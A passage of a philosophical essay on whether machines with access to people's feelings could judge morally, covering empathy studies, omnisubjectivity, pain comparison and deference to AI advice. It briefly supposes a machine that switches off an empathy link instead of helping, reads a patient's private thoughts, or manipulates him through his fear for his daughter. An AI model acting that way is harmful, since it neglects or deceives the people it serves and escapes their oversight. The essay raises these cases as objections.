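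Pearce could say that this supports him, since the offenders did not ordinarily represent what others felt. But it also suggests that they could do so and seldom did. If so, giving a machine the ability would not guarantee that it used it. The study did not test whether the offenders became kinder while they were empathising. Brain activity in the right areas also does not prove that they felt what the people in the films felt, so the study does not settle the matter.

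Another study from the same year bears more directly on Hare. Jean Decety and his colleagues showed 121 prisoners pictures of painful injuries and asked them to imagine the injury happening to themselves or to someone else. Prisoners who scored high for psychopathy had typical brain responses when they imagined their own pain but not when they imagined another person's. Hare's third step starts from imagining the pain as one's own, and this result is a reason to doubt that doing so leads to concern about someone else's pain.

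### Turning away

Even people who do feel another's distress don't always help. In 1981 Daniel Batson and his colleagues had 44 women students watch another student, Elaine, pretend to receive electric shocks. The women thought the shocks were real, and were given the chance to take her place. Some believed Elaine's values and interests were much like their own, which the researchers expected to make them more concerned for her, while others believed she was quite different. In each group, some could leave after two rounds of shocks, while the rest would have to watch all ten if they didn't help.

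Among those who thought Elaine was different, 64 per cent took her place when they had to keep watching, but only 18 per cent did when they could leave. Among those who thought she was like them, 82 per cent took her place when they had to stay and 91 per cent did when they could leave. Batson concluded that distress makes people want to end their own discomfort, and that concern makes them want to end the other person's. Each group contained only 11 women. Psychologists still argue about the explanation. Robert Cialdini and his colleagues later proposed that people help those in whom they see something of themselves, in which case the helpers were not entirely selfless.

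This is a problem for the idea that a copy of someone's pain would bring the right motive with it. Someone in agony wants the agony to stop, and a perfect copy of his state would include that wish. But the mind that received the copy could satisfy the wish by getting rid of the copy, without helping him. A nurse who can't bear the groaning man's pain may treat him, or she may move to the other end of the ward. A machine that shared his pain through a link could switch off the link, which would probably be quicker than getting him treated.

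Training experiments suggest that sharing distress and wanting to relieve it can develop separately. In a study published in 2014, Olga Klimecki, Tania Singer and their colleagues first trained volunteers to share the feelings of people who were suffering. Afterwards, videos of distressed people made the volunteers feel worse. The researchers then trained them in compassion by having them practise warmth and goodwill towards others, and their negative feelings fell while their positive ones rose. A machine's feelings, if it had any, might not work this way. But if they did, its designers would have to give it goodwill as well as access to others' feelings, and a machine with goodwill might need only an accurate report of a person's pain to want to help.

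## Whether one mind could hold every perspective and still reach a verdict

A machine with goodwill and full access to what everyone feels would still have to disappoint somebody, because people want incompatible things. Some philosophers doubt that a mind that fully appreciated every side could choose between them. Their objection began as a criticism of a theory about what is good for a single person.

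### Rosati on the ideal advisor

According to the full-information theory of individual good, what is good for you is whatever you would want for yourself if you fully understood your situation and all the lives open to you, including what each would feel like. Philosophers call the fully informed version of you your ideal advisor. Don Loeb's *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) explains the theory's appeal. A thirsty man stops wanting to drink from a glass when he learns that it holds poison. Someone who wants to see a man hanged loses that desire on learning that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused. In both cases, the extra information seems to have improved the desire.

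Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal behind the full-information theory as a "birds-eye point of view" that takes in every point of view you would have in your different possible lives. She thinks nobody could occupy it. Norlin (1995), who reviewed her paper, explains why. You can compare liquorice ice cream with peach because eating either one doesn't change your tastes. But someone deciding whether to become attentive and sympathetic or to stay resolutely obtuse is also deciding which sensibilities to develop and which to lose. Normal people have to be a certain sort of person to appreciate either life fully. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to change so completely between them that she would have no character of her own, and so no basis for preferring either.

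David Sobel had raised similar problems in 1994. He argued that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life may leave them unable to experience another without bias. An ideal advisor would therefore have to live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. A LessWrong post co-written by crazy88 sets out Sobel's objections. Suddenly remembering a life, after living many others, is very different from living it, so the advisor might misjudge it. The process might also drive her mad, or she might become so used to perfection that she decided her ordinary self would be better off dead. Since people's outlooks change over time, each person would also have many ideal advisors, who might disagree. Loeb rejected the theory too, partly because learning enough about one's possible lives would take lifetimes.

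A fast machine might not need lifetimes to take in every perspective, and it could store memories separately without having to forget any. Norlin's reply to Rosati allows for such a mind. He says she has shown that trying to imagine an ideal advisor leads to vexing problems, but not that such an advisor is impossible. He also points out that her arguments apply only to theories that require complete knowledge of one's options, and suggests that she might accept a theory that required only as much knowledge as the person can have. A machine judge could likewise aim to understand people better than we do without understanding them perfectly.

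Rosati, Sobel and Loeb were all writing about one person's good, but the same problem arises in judgments between people. For example, a council might have to decide whether to allow a motorcycle track next to a monastery. To appreciate both sides fully, a judge would have to love the silence as the monks do and the roar of the engines as the riders do. The judge would find the track an outrage while sharing the monks' sensibility, and would find the valley dead without the track while sharing the riders'. A mind that fully adopted each sensibility in turn would therefore agree with whichever side's it had adopted last.

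The problem is easier in one respect when the judgment is between different people. Your ideal advisor has to be a version of you, or her wishes would not show what is good for you. A judge between monks and riders does not have to resemble either, so it can have a character of its own. But someone then has to justify that character, because a machine that happened to like quiet would favour the monks.

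Rosati also argued that what is good for a person must connect with what she cares about, and that an ideal advisor's wishes might not. A person with no empathy may be unmoved to learn what an empathetic version of herself would want. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self craves it. A rider who doesn't care about silence might likewise be unmoved by a ruling based on a monk's feelings.

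Current language models somewhat resemble Rosati's chameleon-like advisor. Sofroniew and colleagues found nothing in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that consistently tracked its own character's feelings, yet the model had clear preferences among activities. So a system can apparently represent many characters' feelings and still rank its options. But this is only weak evidence against Rosati, because a model might represent a monk's peace without coming close to fully appreciating it.

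### Votes in place of a single view

The LessWrong post discussed coherent extrapolated volition, AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. To get round Sobel's objections, crazy88 and a co-author adapted an idea of Bostrom's. The AI would simulate many versions of a person, developed in different ways from different starting points, instead of making one advisor live every life. Some of these versions would sit in a parliament, where they could vote and make trades. Nobody would have to forget anything, and the parliament would have a procedure for settling disagreements.

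The post offers this as a way to estimate what a person values, so some error is acceptable. But no member of the parliament would have lived all the lives, so each might misjudge the others. And if most of a person's possible lives would drive him insane, choosing members at random could lead to "a vote by the mad".

The same procedure could include monks and riders, but choosing the voting rule would then be a moral decision. With twelve monks and three hundred riders, the monks would lose every vote in which each person counted once. Giving more votes to people who cared more would require a way to compare how much they cared, and trading would help the monks only if they had something the riders wanted. In a parliament, no single mind has to occupy every perspective, but someone still has to decide how much each perspective counts.

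### Zagzebski's total empathy

The best answer to Rosati comes from the philosophy of religion. In *Omnisubjectivity* (2008), Zagzebski tried to explain how God could know what his creatures experience, using human empathy as her model.

She borrows an example from Julinna Oxley, who gets on well with her own mother and has a friend whose mother has died after a difficult relationship. To empathise, Oxley imagines her friend's loss, with her friend's history, rather than the loss of her own mother, and comes to feel a mixture of grief, anger and guilt. This is Smith's more demanding exchange. But Oxley also keeps her own perspective, since her friendship is what makes her want to understand. She knows throughout that her grief is a copy of her friend's, and that she would have no reason to feel it if her friend stopped grieving.

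Zagzebski defines total empathy as copying all of another's conscious states in this way, including beliefs, sensations, moods, desires and choices as well as emotions. In perfect total empathy, each copy matches the original in quality and strength, and the empathizer knows it is a copy. Omnisubjectivity is perfect total empathy with every conscious being, including dogs, bats and fish.

Rosati's advisor seems to lose her own character by becoming one sort of person after another, whereas Zagzebski's knower keeps its own perspective while holding copies of other people's. This works partly because, Zagzebski argues, a copy of a judgment is not itself a judgment. You can see the world as a flat-earther sees it, with all his certainty, and still believe that the earth is round. She thinks the same is true of choices, but not of emotions, since to empathise with surprise is to feel surprised.

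A mind with total empathy would feel the father's heartbreak that his daughter is marrying a man of another race. It would also have a copy of his judgment that the marriage is a disgrace, but having that copy would not make it share the judgment. Similarly, it could hold both the monks' and the riders' views of the track without contradicting itself.

However, emotions may not separate so neatly from judgments. The father is heartbroken because he thinks the marriage is a disgrace. A mind that did not think so might feel something closer to what we feel for a character in a novel. Zagzebski reports Alvin Goldman's view that this happens in people, because the empathiser's own beliefs immediately alter the emotion she has imitated. Perfect total empathy would avoid this by definition, but that does not explain how a mind could do it.

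Much of the model depends on its subject being God. Zagzebski accepts the traditional view that God knows people's minds directly. A machine would have to build its copies from words, faces or brain recordings, and Zagzebski says that an accurate copy of someone's feeling counts as knowledge only if its accuracy is not accidental. The machine's empathy would therefore be limited by the quality of its evidence. It would also have to be sentient to copy emotions as she describes, although it would not need to copy those of every creature, such as the bats, to judge the dispute about the track.

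Theists also believe that God is perfectly good, so Zagzebski need not worry about the perspective from which he views his copies. But a machine would get its own perspective from its designers and its training. Total empathy shows how a mind could take in many perspectives without losing its own, but a cruel or foolish mind could do this too. Zagzebski notes that someone may empathise with a suicide bomber's victims, or with the bomber, simply to understand them.

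### Whether the copies have to be felt

Six philosophers responded to Zagzebski's 2023 book on omnisubjectivity in a 2025 issue of the Polish journal *Roczniki Filozoficzne*. Hasker (2025), in *Omnisubjectivity*, agrees that God grasps every human feeling directly, but denies that God shares them all. Suppose someone needs to suffer to see that he must repent. He wants the suffering to stop, but a perfectly good God cannot share that wish. Nor can God share a man's pleasure at having done something vile. Similarly, a nurse giving a child an injection can completely understand how much he wants her to stop without sharing that wish.

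Keller (2025), in *On Omnisubjectivity*, distinguishes two senses of taking up someone's perspective. Anyone can understand to some extent how things look from another perspective, but occupying it seems impossible. Keller uses the philosopher John Perry's story of following a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. God cannot believe "I am the messy shopper", because God is not that shopper. A mind that believed everything its patients believed would also think both "I am in pain" and "I am not in pain". Zagzebski's distinction deals with this problem, since a mind could copy both thoughts without believing either.

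Keller takes more seriously the possibility that God perfectly grasps how every experience feels. Keller doubts the view, held by many philosophers, that the only way to know a feeling from the inside is to have it. David Hume suggested that someone who had seen every shade of blue except one could imagine the missing shade. Someone who has seen a red cube and a blue sphere can imagine a blue cube. A more powerful mind might fill much larger gaps, though Keller does not know how large, or how much experience it would need to start with. Hardly anyone thinks that Jackson's Mary could work out what red looks like from seeing only black and white. If such a power is possible, a machine might come to know many feelings from a few of its own, but it would need to already have some.

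Keller also questions how much this inside knowledge would add. He does not know exactly what it is like to be his wife, but he knows her very well from the outside, in some ways better than she knows herself. God's outside knowledge of her would be perfect, and Keller does not see why she should want God to have inside knowledge too. In *Replies to Comments on Omnisubjectivity*, Zagzebski (2025) answers that God could judge her more justly and care for her more completely if he knew what it was like to be her. Zagzebski may be right about God, but Keller's point is more useful for thinking about machines. Even if inside knowledge is better, a machine would first have to acquire very good outside knowledge, and this might be enough for most decisions.

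The moral objection is that if a copy of an emotion is an emotion, then a God who copies a murderer's hatred feels hatred. Zagzebski responds in her replies that it is important to the empathy model that "knowing what hate is like is not feeling hate", which is hard to reconcile with her earlier paper. She likes an example from T. J. Mawson, another contributor, who points out that remembering yesterday's headache does not set back your recovery from it.

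Both positions create a problem for a machine. If copies are real feelings, a machine that perfectly copied a pain of 9 would add a second pain of 9, and one that copied the suffering of every patient in a hospital would double it. The LessWrong post raises a related worry, that accurate simulations of people might themselves be beings we owe something to.

If a machine's copies of feelings are not real feelings, it might underestimate how bad people's experiences are. Zagzebski says in her replies that good experiences are better than an imaginative grasp of them, and that if so, bad experiences must be worse. A judge who relied on imagination would then underestimate all suffering. This would not affect comparisons if imagination weakened every pain in the same proportion. But if it weakened agony more than mild aches, the judge would be biased against people in agony.

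Copying also raises a problem about time. Hasker argues that direct awareness of an experience must last as long as the experience does, just as watching a dive live takes as long as the dive. Zagzebski replies that a direct grasp need not be simultaneous, and in her book she argued that a compressed copy need not be inferior. Readers, for example, often go through hours of a character's life in a few seconds. A machine that had to judge quickly between two patients' nights of toothache might need such copies. But much of what is bad about a night of toothache is how long it lasts, and it is hard to see how a three-second copy could preserve that.

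Green (2026), in *Omnisubjectivity, counteractuals, and relating perfectly to subjectivity*, objects that even a perfect copy of an experience is not the experience, just as visiting an exact replica of Notre Dame is not visiting Notre Dame. In his example, a child breaks her arm falling off a trampoline. Her father sees it happen, while her mother hears about it on the phone and imagines it. The mother could have imagined the same thing if the child had never fallen, but the father is in contact with the event itself.

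Contact of this kind may matter a great deal if one wants God to be with people in their suffering. It matters less for a judge, who needs accurate information, just as an architect could learn the height of the nave from the replica. But another of Green's points does apply to machines. Before anyone can simulate a child's feelings, they need some information about what the child is going through, or they would not know which of many possible feelings to simulate. Green proposes that God perceives creatures' states and recognises them as imperfect reflections of his own mind. A machine could not use this method, because human feelings are not reflections of its mind.

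### Twins who share sensations

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, twins born in Canada in 2006 and joined at the head, are a well-known case of two people who seem to share sensations directly. A bridge of tissue connects their thalami, the parts of the brain that relay signals from the senses. When doctors covered one girl's eyes and flashed a light in her sister's, they recorded a response in the brain of the girl who could not see it.

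Susan Dominus reported in The New York Times Magazine in 2011 that one of the twins, Krista, likes ketchup and the other, Tatiana, does not. The family discovered this when Tatiana tried to scrape ketchup off her own tongue while only Krista was eating it. Dominus often heard each girl say "I" but never heard either say "we".

The ketchup story suggests that someone can receive another person's sensation and keep her own preferences, much as Zagzebski's model requires. Perhaps both girls experienced the same taste and reacted to it differently. But the taste itself may have become unpleasant in Tatiana's brain, in which case the link did not show her what ketchup was like for Krista. A machine linked to a patient's brain might make the same sort of mistake and experience the patient's nausea as unbearable when the patient hardly minded it.

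The philosopher Tom Cochrane has argued that the twins probably share some experiences, while accepting that no experiment can show this directly. Much of the evidence comes from their family and from a few tests done when the girls were very young. The link also seems to carry mainly sensations and some control of movement, so it provides little evidence about whether a mind could share something as complicated as a monk's love of silence.

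### Comparing one person's pain with another's

Suppose an anaesthetist can spend the next hour with either one man or ten other patients. If she treats the man, his pain will be 0 and each of the others' will be 3. If she treats the ten, his pain will be 9 and each of theirs will be 2. Treating the ten therefore reduces total pain by 10 − 9 = 1 point, provided that a point stands for the same amount of suffering anywhere on the scale and for every patient.

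Either assumption could be wrong. Suppose each of the man's points is worth *k* of the other patients' points. The total is 10 − 9*k*, which is positive only if *k* is less than about 1.11. If his points are 12 per cent worse than theirs, the anaesthetist should stay with him, at least if she is trying to reduce total suffering.

In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi proposed that we could compare different people's well-being by asking which person we would rather be, taking on that person's preferences as well as their circumstances. Greaves and Lederman (2018), in *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, call preferences of this kind extended preferences. They argue that extended preferences make better sense than critics have supposed, but are not a promising way to compare people's well-being for theories that equate well-being with satisfied preferences.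 One difficulty is that two judges might know exactly what two lives were like and still disagree about which they would rather have.

A machine with total empathy could compare its copies of both patients' pains directly, as you might compare your own toothache with your headache, but the comparison would be reliable only if the copies were at the right strength. To check that its copy of the man's pain was as strong as the original, the machine would need to compare a feeling in its own mind with a feeling in his, which is the kind of comparison that copying was supposed to make possible. If it made his pain a fifth too strong and copied everyone else's accurately, it could not discover the mistake by examining the copies.

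A machine could also use other evidence to compare two people's pain without feeling it. If the two have similar brains, injuries and brain activity, and would give up about as much to be rid of the pain, they are probably suffering to a similar degree. This evidence would be less useful for comparing a man with a hen, because their brains and choices differ so much more.

Rosati mentions that the philosopher Allan Gibbard defended a nineteenth-century view, held by Henry Sidgwick among others, that comparing feelings is as much a problem within one life as between two. When you say that this year's toothache is worse than last year's, you rely on memory, and you cannot have last year's toothache again to check. Most people trust such comparisons anyway. If Gibbard is right, we should not demand more certainty when we compare different people's feelings, nor expect the problem to vanish once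 one mind holds them all.

Rough comparisons may be enough. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, proposes a mathematical model in which we can rank some pairs of mental states but not others. Suppose better access showed only that *k* was between 0.8 and 1.2. The total in the anaesthetist's case could be anything from −0.8 to 2.8, so she would not know which choice reduced suffering more. But if the man stood to lose only 4 points, the total would be between 5.2 and 6.8, and treating the ten would reduce suffering more whatever the value of *k*. A machine that narrowed the range would therefore settle more cases, even if it could not settle all of them.

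### Whose loss it is

Now suppose that access has solved this problem completely, and that the man's 9 points really are equal to nine of the other patients' points. A mind that lived through all eleven hours as its own might send the anaesthetist to the ten. It would lose 9 points and gain 10, much as someone might put up with one terrible hour to have ten slightly better ones.

John Rawls, the American political philosopher, objected to this way of thinking in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He thought that utilitarians go wrong by imagining a sympathetic spectator who experiences everybody's desires as his own, and then letting him choose for a whole society as one person would choose for himself. "Utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons," he wrote. In the hospital, one man loses 9 and gets nothing in return, while the gain of 10 is spread among other people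 who each get no more than 1. Philosophers now call Rawls's argument the separateness of persons objection, and it applies directly to Pearce's hope that a superintelligence would feel everyone's pain as its own.

Other ways of combining people's interests give different answers. The table includes a second case, in which the man would lose 11 points instead of 9.

| How the judge decides | He would lose 9 | He would lose 11 |
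|---|---|---|
| Adds up all gains and losses | Treat the ten (+1) | Stay with him (−1) |
| Gives each patient one vote | Treat the ten (10 to 1) | Treat the ten (10 to 1) |
| Compares him with each of the others separately | Stay with him (9 against 1) | Stay with him (11 against 1) |
| Avoids the worst outcome for any one person | Stay with him | Stay with him |

Only the judge who adds up everyone's losses changes her mind when the loss goes from 9 to 11. Knowing more precisely how much everyone suffers would be most useful to someone who had already decided to add, but it is no reason to start adding.

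Scanlon gives an example in which adding up people's experiences seems clearly wrong. Jones, who works at a television station, is trapped under equipment that is giving him painful electric shocks. To free him, his colleagues would have to interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Most people think they should free him at once, however many viewers are watching. A mind that felt every viewer's irritation might find that together it outweighed Jones's pain, and leave him there until the match was over. But comparing people one at a time can also go wrong. In Rabinowicz's example, doing so meant that a lecturer's wish to cycle overrode the wishes of two students, which were nearly as strong.

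Rawls proposed that people should choose the principles for their society without knowing who they would turn out to be. If the eleven patients chose in this way, each would have a one in eleven chance of being the man. The expected gain from treating the ten would be 1 ÷ 11, or about 0.09 points. Harsanyi thought that a rational person would choose whatever had the highest expected value, and so should choose to treat the ten. Rawls thought it unreasonable to gamble when the worst outcome was so bad and there was so little to gain, though he meant his principles for a society's main institutions, not for a hospital's staff. They could have agreed about exactly how much each patient would suffer and still disagreed about what to do.

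In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that being the same person over time consists only in connections such as those of memory and character, which can be stronger or weaker. If he was right, the boundaries between people are less deep than we tend to think, and it may be less of a mistake to add up different people's gains and losses as we would those of one person. But Parfit saw that someone could also draw the opposite conclusion. If a man of seventy is only loosely connected to himself at twenty, perhaps it is unfair for the young man to impose great burdens on the old one, much as it would be unfair to impose them on a stranger. Feeling everyone's pain would not settle which conclusion to draw.

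Zagzebski's knower would at least be better placed to consider Rawls's objection than a mind that lived all eleven hours as its own. Hasker stresses that an omnisubjective God would know immediately whose experience each one was. A machine with total empathy would likewise know that all 9 points of pain belonged to one man and the relief to other people. Whether it thought this mattered would depend on the perspective it judged from.

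## Whether people could check such insight, and whether they should defer to it

Suppose the machine advises the anaesthetist to stay with the man, because the others are not entitled to small gains at his expense. She cannot observe his pain directly to check the machine's estimate, and she has no list of correct answers to check its moral judgment against. Psychologists can test estimates of pain by comparing them with what the patient says, but this method works least well for testing the best observers.

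### When the man says four

Suppose the man rates his pain at 4 out of 10 and the machine rates it at 8. On the usual test of empathic accuracy, the machine is off by 4 points. But perhaps the pain really is an 8, and he said 4 because his daughter is sitting beside him and he does not want to frighten her. The table adds a nurse, who guesses 5, and a second machine, which has learned only to predict the number a patient will say.

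| Observer | Estimate | Error against what he says (4) | Error if his pain is really 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine that predicts his answer | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Machine that judges his pain correctly | 8 | 4 | 0 |

The test ranks the observers in exactly the wrong order, and gives a perfect score to the machine that repeats his white lie.

This matters less while observers are inaccurate. Suppose 81 per cent of the variation in patients' ratings comes from real differences in pain, and the rest from unrelated errors in reporting. A perfect observer's estimates would then correlate with the ratings at 0.9, the square root of 0.81. Triage nurses' estimates correlated at only 0.61, so a machine could improve on them a great deal before patients' errors hid its progress. Near 0.9, though, the test would start to favour a machine that predicted how patients describe their pain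 over one that judged the pain itself correctly.

People can lie about their pain, but it is harder to see how they could be sincerely wrong about it. Many philosophers have thought that a pain is exactly as bad as it seems to the person who has it. People are more easily mistaken about their motives. Kawall allows that people's true motives may be hidden even from themselves, and quotes the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, who thinks that others may notice a person's hostility to the old or the disabled when that person cannot. If machines ever know people better than people know themselves, this will probably happen with grudges and prejudices before it happens with pain.

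Researchers could also look for evidence that does not depend on what the man says at the time. The next morning, with his daughter gone, he might admit that it was an 8. But memory has faults too. In 1996 Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman reported that patients' memories of how painful a colonoscopy was reflected the worst moment and the last few minutes, and depended little on how long it lasted.

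The man's brain activity might help too. Programs that detect pain in brain scans learned from the ratings of laboratory volunteers, who had no daughter to protect, so a scan could expose an understatement that was specific to him. The machine could also predict a choice, for example that he will accept a stronger injection even if it means staying overnight. If his pain were really a 4, he would probably rather go home, but he might also refuse the injection because he hated needles, even if he were in agony.

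A hospital could combine these methods by collecting cases in which the machine and a consenting patient disagreed by at least 3 points, and keeping the machine's ratings sealed so that nobody could use them to sway the patient. If patients' later corrections, brain scans and choices all tended to support the machine's ratings, chance would be an unlikely explanation. This would be good evidence that the ratings revealed more about patients' pain than the patients had told anyone, but it would not show whether the machine was right to put the man ahead of the other ten.

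### Anticipating a perfect judge

People could compare the machine's verdict with that of Firth's ideal observer if they knew what the observer would think. Sayre-McCord (1994), in *On Why Hume's “General Point of View” Isn't Ideal–and Shouldn't Be*, explains why David Hume might have doubted that people could know this. An ideal observer takes into account every effect of someone's character on everyone, however remote. We know few of these effects and disagree about many of them, so "we cannot begin to anticipate what her reactions might be". Two nurses who disagree about whether strict visiting hours harm patients will each expect the observer to agree with her. Hume's own standard, the general point of view, is less demanding because we consider only how someone's character tends to affect the people close to her, leaving luck aside.

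Kawall notes that Sayre-McCord offers these worries to explain Hume's thinking, and does not himself use them to argue against ideal observer theories. In a footnote, Sayre-McCord grants that everyone's best estimate of the observer's reaction might be enough to settle disputes, although he doubts it.

Kawall answers that ideal observer theory explains what makes acts right, not how to deliberate. A father who runs into a burning house for his child does the right thing without thinking about ideal observers. When people do need to deliberate, they can expose each other's biases in conversation or learn from someone of proven goodness. He suggests Dorothy Day, who co-founded the Catholic Worker movement and opened a house for the homeless. Nothing suggests that Day let the motion of distant comets affect her decisions, so we have little reason to think that a virtuous ideal observer would.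 We can't be certain, but knowledge rarely requires certainty. Hume's standard has the same difficulty, because two people can each be convinced that they have reached the general point of view and still disagree.

This is a good defence of the theory, but it helps less with checking a machine. Day is a guide to cases that she and other decent, well-informed people would agree about. A machine with greater moral insight would sometimes disagree with all of them, and they could not then tell us whether it was right.

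Ben-Moshe is sceptical of some of Kawall's answers and describes a standard that people could build from their own shared experience. A slaveholder may learn to judge disputes between slaveholders without favouring himself or his friends, yet still give the slaves' interests no weight. If he learns more about the slaves and imagines himself in their situation, he may begin to count their interests, become better at imagining being one of them, and finally see them as his equals.

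Ben-Moshe's example is John Newton, an English slave-ship captain who became an abolitionist. In a 1788 essay, Newton disputed the claim that African parents commonly sold their children. He wrote that he had never heard of a case, and that he had often slept in African towns with only a mat for a door and felt safer than anyone could in London.

People could test a machine in a similar way. If it condemned a practice that nearly everyone accepted, they could learn the facts it relied on, listen to those the practice affected, and see whether they came to agree. The test would be slow. Newton published his essay more than thirty years after he left the slave trade. The test would also favour beings that people easily sympathise with. Sayre-McCord thinks Hume would ask anyone who wanted to count the pains of all sentient creatures why we should care about those we feel nothing for. If few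 people can sympathise with fish, a machine that correctly condemned fishing might never pass.

### Trusting the record

A quicker method would be to check the machine's claims wherever we can and, once it has a good record, trust it where we can't. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, considers the objection that to find out whether a moral adviser has been right, we must already be able to recognise right answers, so we seem not to need the adviser. He does not think this objection is decisive. Someone who judges one range of values well might check an adviser on those and then trust it about others. People also trust scientists whose work they could never check, because others vouch for them.

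These replies assume that an adviser's skill carries over from the cases people have checked to those they haven't. A record of accurate pain ratings is a reason to trust the machine's next pain rating, but not its moral judgments.

A record of sound moral verdicts would be better evidence, but it could reveal little about which values produced them. Suppose a hospital tests the machine on 1,000 past cases. In 990 of them, a machine that cared only about total suffering would give the same verdict as one that also cared about promises and consent, so a perfect score on those cases would not favor either description of the machine. The hospital could distinguish the two only by the remaining 10 cases, such as that of the nurse who read a dead man's letters, and its own ethicists disagree about those. The record would still be useful for exposing a machine that was callous or confused about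 ordinary cases.

People may not pay much attention to a model's track record. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found that people who took moral advice from a language model seemed to judge each reply separately and did not base their trust on the model's past performance.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026 and used in training, allows for the same uncertainty. It says Claude should generally put safety, meaning not undermining appropriate human oversight, ahead of its own ethical judgment when the two conflict. Anthropic chose this priority because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. If Claude's judgment is sometimes better than its overseers', the priority will sometimes lead to worse decisions, but nobody can currently reliably tell a model with better judgment from one that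 is confidently wrong.

### Google Morals

Some philosophers would hesitate to accept the machine's moral judgments even if everyone knew it was reliable. Howell imagines a phone app called Google Morals, which answers moral questions as a map app gives directions. He happily relies on the map app, but thinks there is something wrong with a person who simply believes whatever Google Morals tells him about eating meat. Philosophers call this kind of reliance moral deference.

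Howell thinks it matters what people defer about. Someone who gives up meat because a scientist tells him that animals suffer has deferred only about a fact, which seems harmless. Someone who already values honesty and honouring her parents might consult a priest about which should come first when her parents ask her whether they raised her well. She is deferring about how to apply her own values, which Howell finds somewhat troubling. He is most troubled by people who adopt an entirely new value because an adviser told them to.

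Better access to others' experiences would mostly give a machine knowledge of facts. If it reports that a patient's pain is an 8 out of 10, a nurse can accept this and still decide for herself what to do. An anaesthetist who has always believed in reducing total suffering is in a different position if the machine concludes that this aim is wrong, because deferring to it would mean giving up her belief.

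*Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013) argues that people who take a moral verdict on trust seldom come to understand why the act is wrong. Hills thinks this understanding is a set of abilities that people acquire by practice, such as following an explanation, giving it in one's own words, and drawing the right conclusion in similar cases. Suppose the machine tells a nurse to stop calling a confused old man "sweetheart". She stops, but she still discusses his bowels in front of his visitors because she has not grasped that the name humiliated him. Hills also thinks an act has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. If the nurse stopped only because the machine told her to, her stopping has no moral worth on this view.

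Howell doubts that last point, since a girl who learns from her priest that lying is wrong may afterwards tell the truth because lying is wrong, not because the priest said so. He also thinks a lack of understanding cannot be the whole problem. He imagines Urkel, who has no moral intuitions but asks Google Morals whether needless pain is bad and whether one may hang an innocent man to prevent a riot, and can then explain and apply the answers brilliantly. Howell admires him less than another character, Ursula, who can hardly explain her actions but reliably does the right thing and feels as she should.

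He concludes that a borrowed belief is often disconnected from the rest of a person's character. The app can tell people to be generous, but they may not want to give or feel glad when they do. Hills replies that people can also care little about a moral belief they reached by their own intuition. Trusting a reliable adviser might be the first step towards better character.

In *Moral Deference*, the philosopher David Enoch defends deference by arguing that we have a duty to minimise the risk of doing wrong. Suppose the nurse gets 7 in 10 hard cases right and the machine gets 9. If she always makes up her own mind, she will wrong someone in three cases out of ten instead of one. The argument is strong when other people bear the risk, as patients do in a hospital. *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a blog post replying to Hills, grants that relying on testimony is often less than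 ideal, but denies that this makes it bad or that we would understand more by ignoring a reliable source.

Even Hills accepts that some people should defer. She discusses the philosopher Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but is bad at spotting it. Jones thinks he should believe the women who tell him that a man is sexist, even when he can't see why. Most of us are similarly bad at spotting the mistreatment of some other people. The example is mainly a reason to listen to those who have the experience, but a machine that had learned from thousands of their accounts might recognize a demeaning remark when none of them was there to point it out.

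*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* proposes that people distrust moral deference because they distrust deferring to an equal, and that this explains the distrust better than rival accounts do. If this is right, the distrust should fade once a machine is plainly a better judge than we are. Howell expects the distrust to remain, because people who simply deferred to Google Morals, an imagined app that answers moral questions, would still seem to lack something even if everyone knew the app was reliable.

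People can also defer to an AI to different degrees. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) discusses how people should treat the judgments of an AI that is more accurate than human experts. Preemptionists, including Zagzebski in her work on human authorities, think that an authority's view should replace one's own reasons. The paper instead defends a total evidence account, in which one weighs the AI's view with everything else one knows. If the machine recommends a strong opioid for the man, but the nurse has just seen him swallow someone else's tablets in the corridor, she should not ignore what she saw just because the machine is usually right.

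If the machine gave its reasons, the nurse could assess them and perhaps come to understand, but people don't always use reasons in this way. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that advice on a moral dilemma influenced people's judgments whether or not it came with an argument, and whether it was attributed to ChatGPT or to a moral adviser. Landes and colleagues found that a model's advice was no more persuasive with good reasons than with none, although absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. A hospital that wanted its nurses to keep their moral understanding might have to ask for their verdicts before showing them the machine's.

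### What people choose not to say

The man who said 4 had chosen to keep something from his daughter, and a screen by his bed displaying an 8 would take that choice away from him. Many people think that reading someone's inner life without permission wrongs him even if it doesn't hurt him. European Union law gives this view some support. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that infer emotions from people's faces, voices or other bodily data in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

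The doctor needs to know that the pain is an 8, and a patient on a ventilator would surely want someone to notice his pain. These are good reasons to detect pain so that it can be treated, but they don't justify finding out what the patient thinks of his wife, which full access to his mind would also reveal. A machine that judged acts only by how they made people feel would still not count spying on his thoughts as wrong, as long as he never found out.

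The same access would make people easier to manipulate. A machine that knew how much the man feared for his daughter could get him to sign a form by mentioning her at the right moment. Howell calls manipulation "a bit of a red herring" in the debate about deference, because adopting another person's moral belief would seem wrong even if a future brain scanner proved that the person sincerely held it. Howell may be right about deference in general, but nobody has such a scanner for machines, and a machine might easily read a patient's feelings when neither he nor his doctor could check its aims.

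Chatbot developers also have their own aims, and *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* concludes that chatbots give them considerable power over users' moral judgments. Well-meaning developers can train a chatbot not to give moral advice, but it may not recognise a moral question.

### The same words from a person

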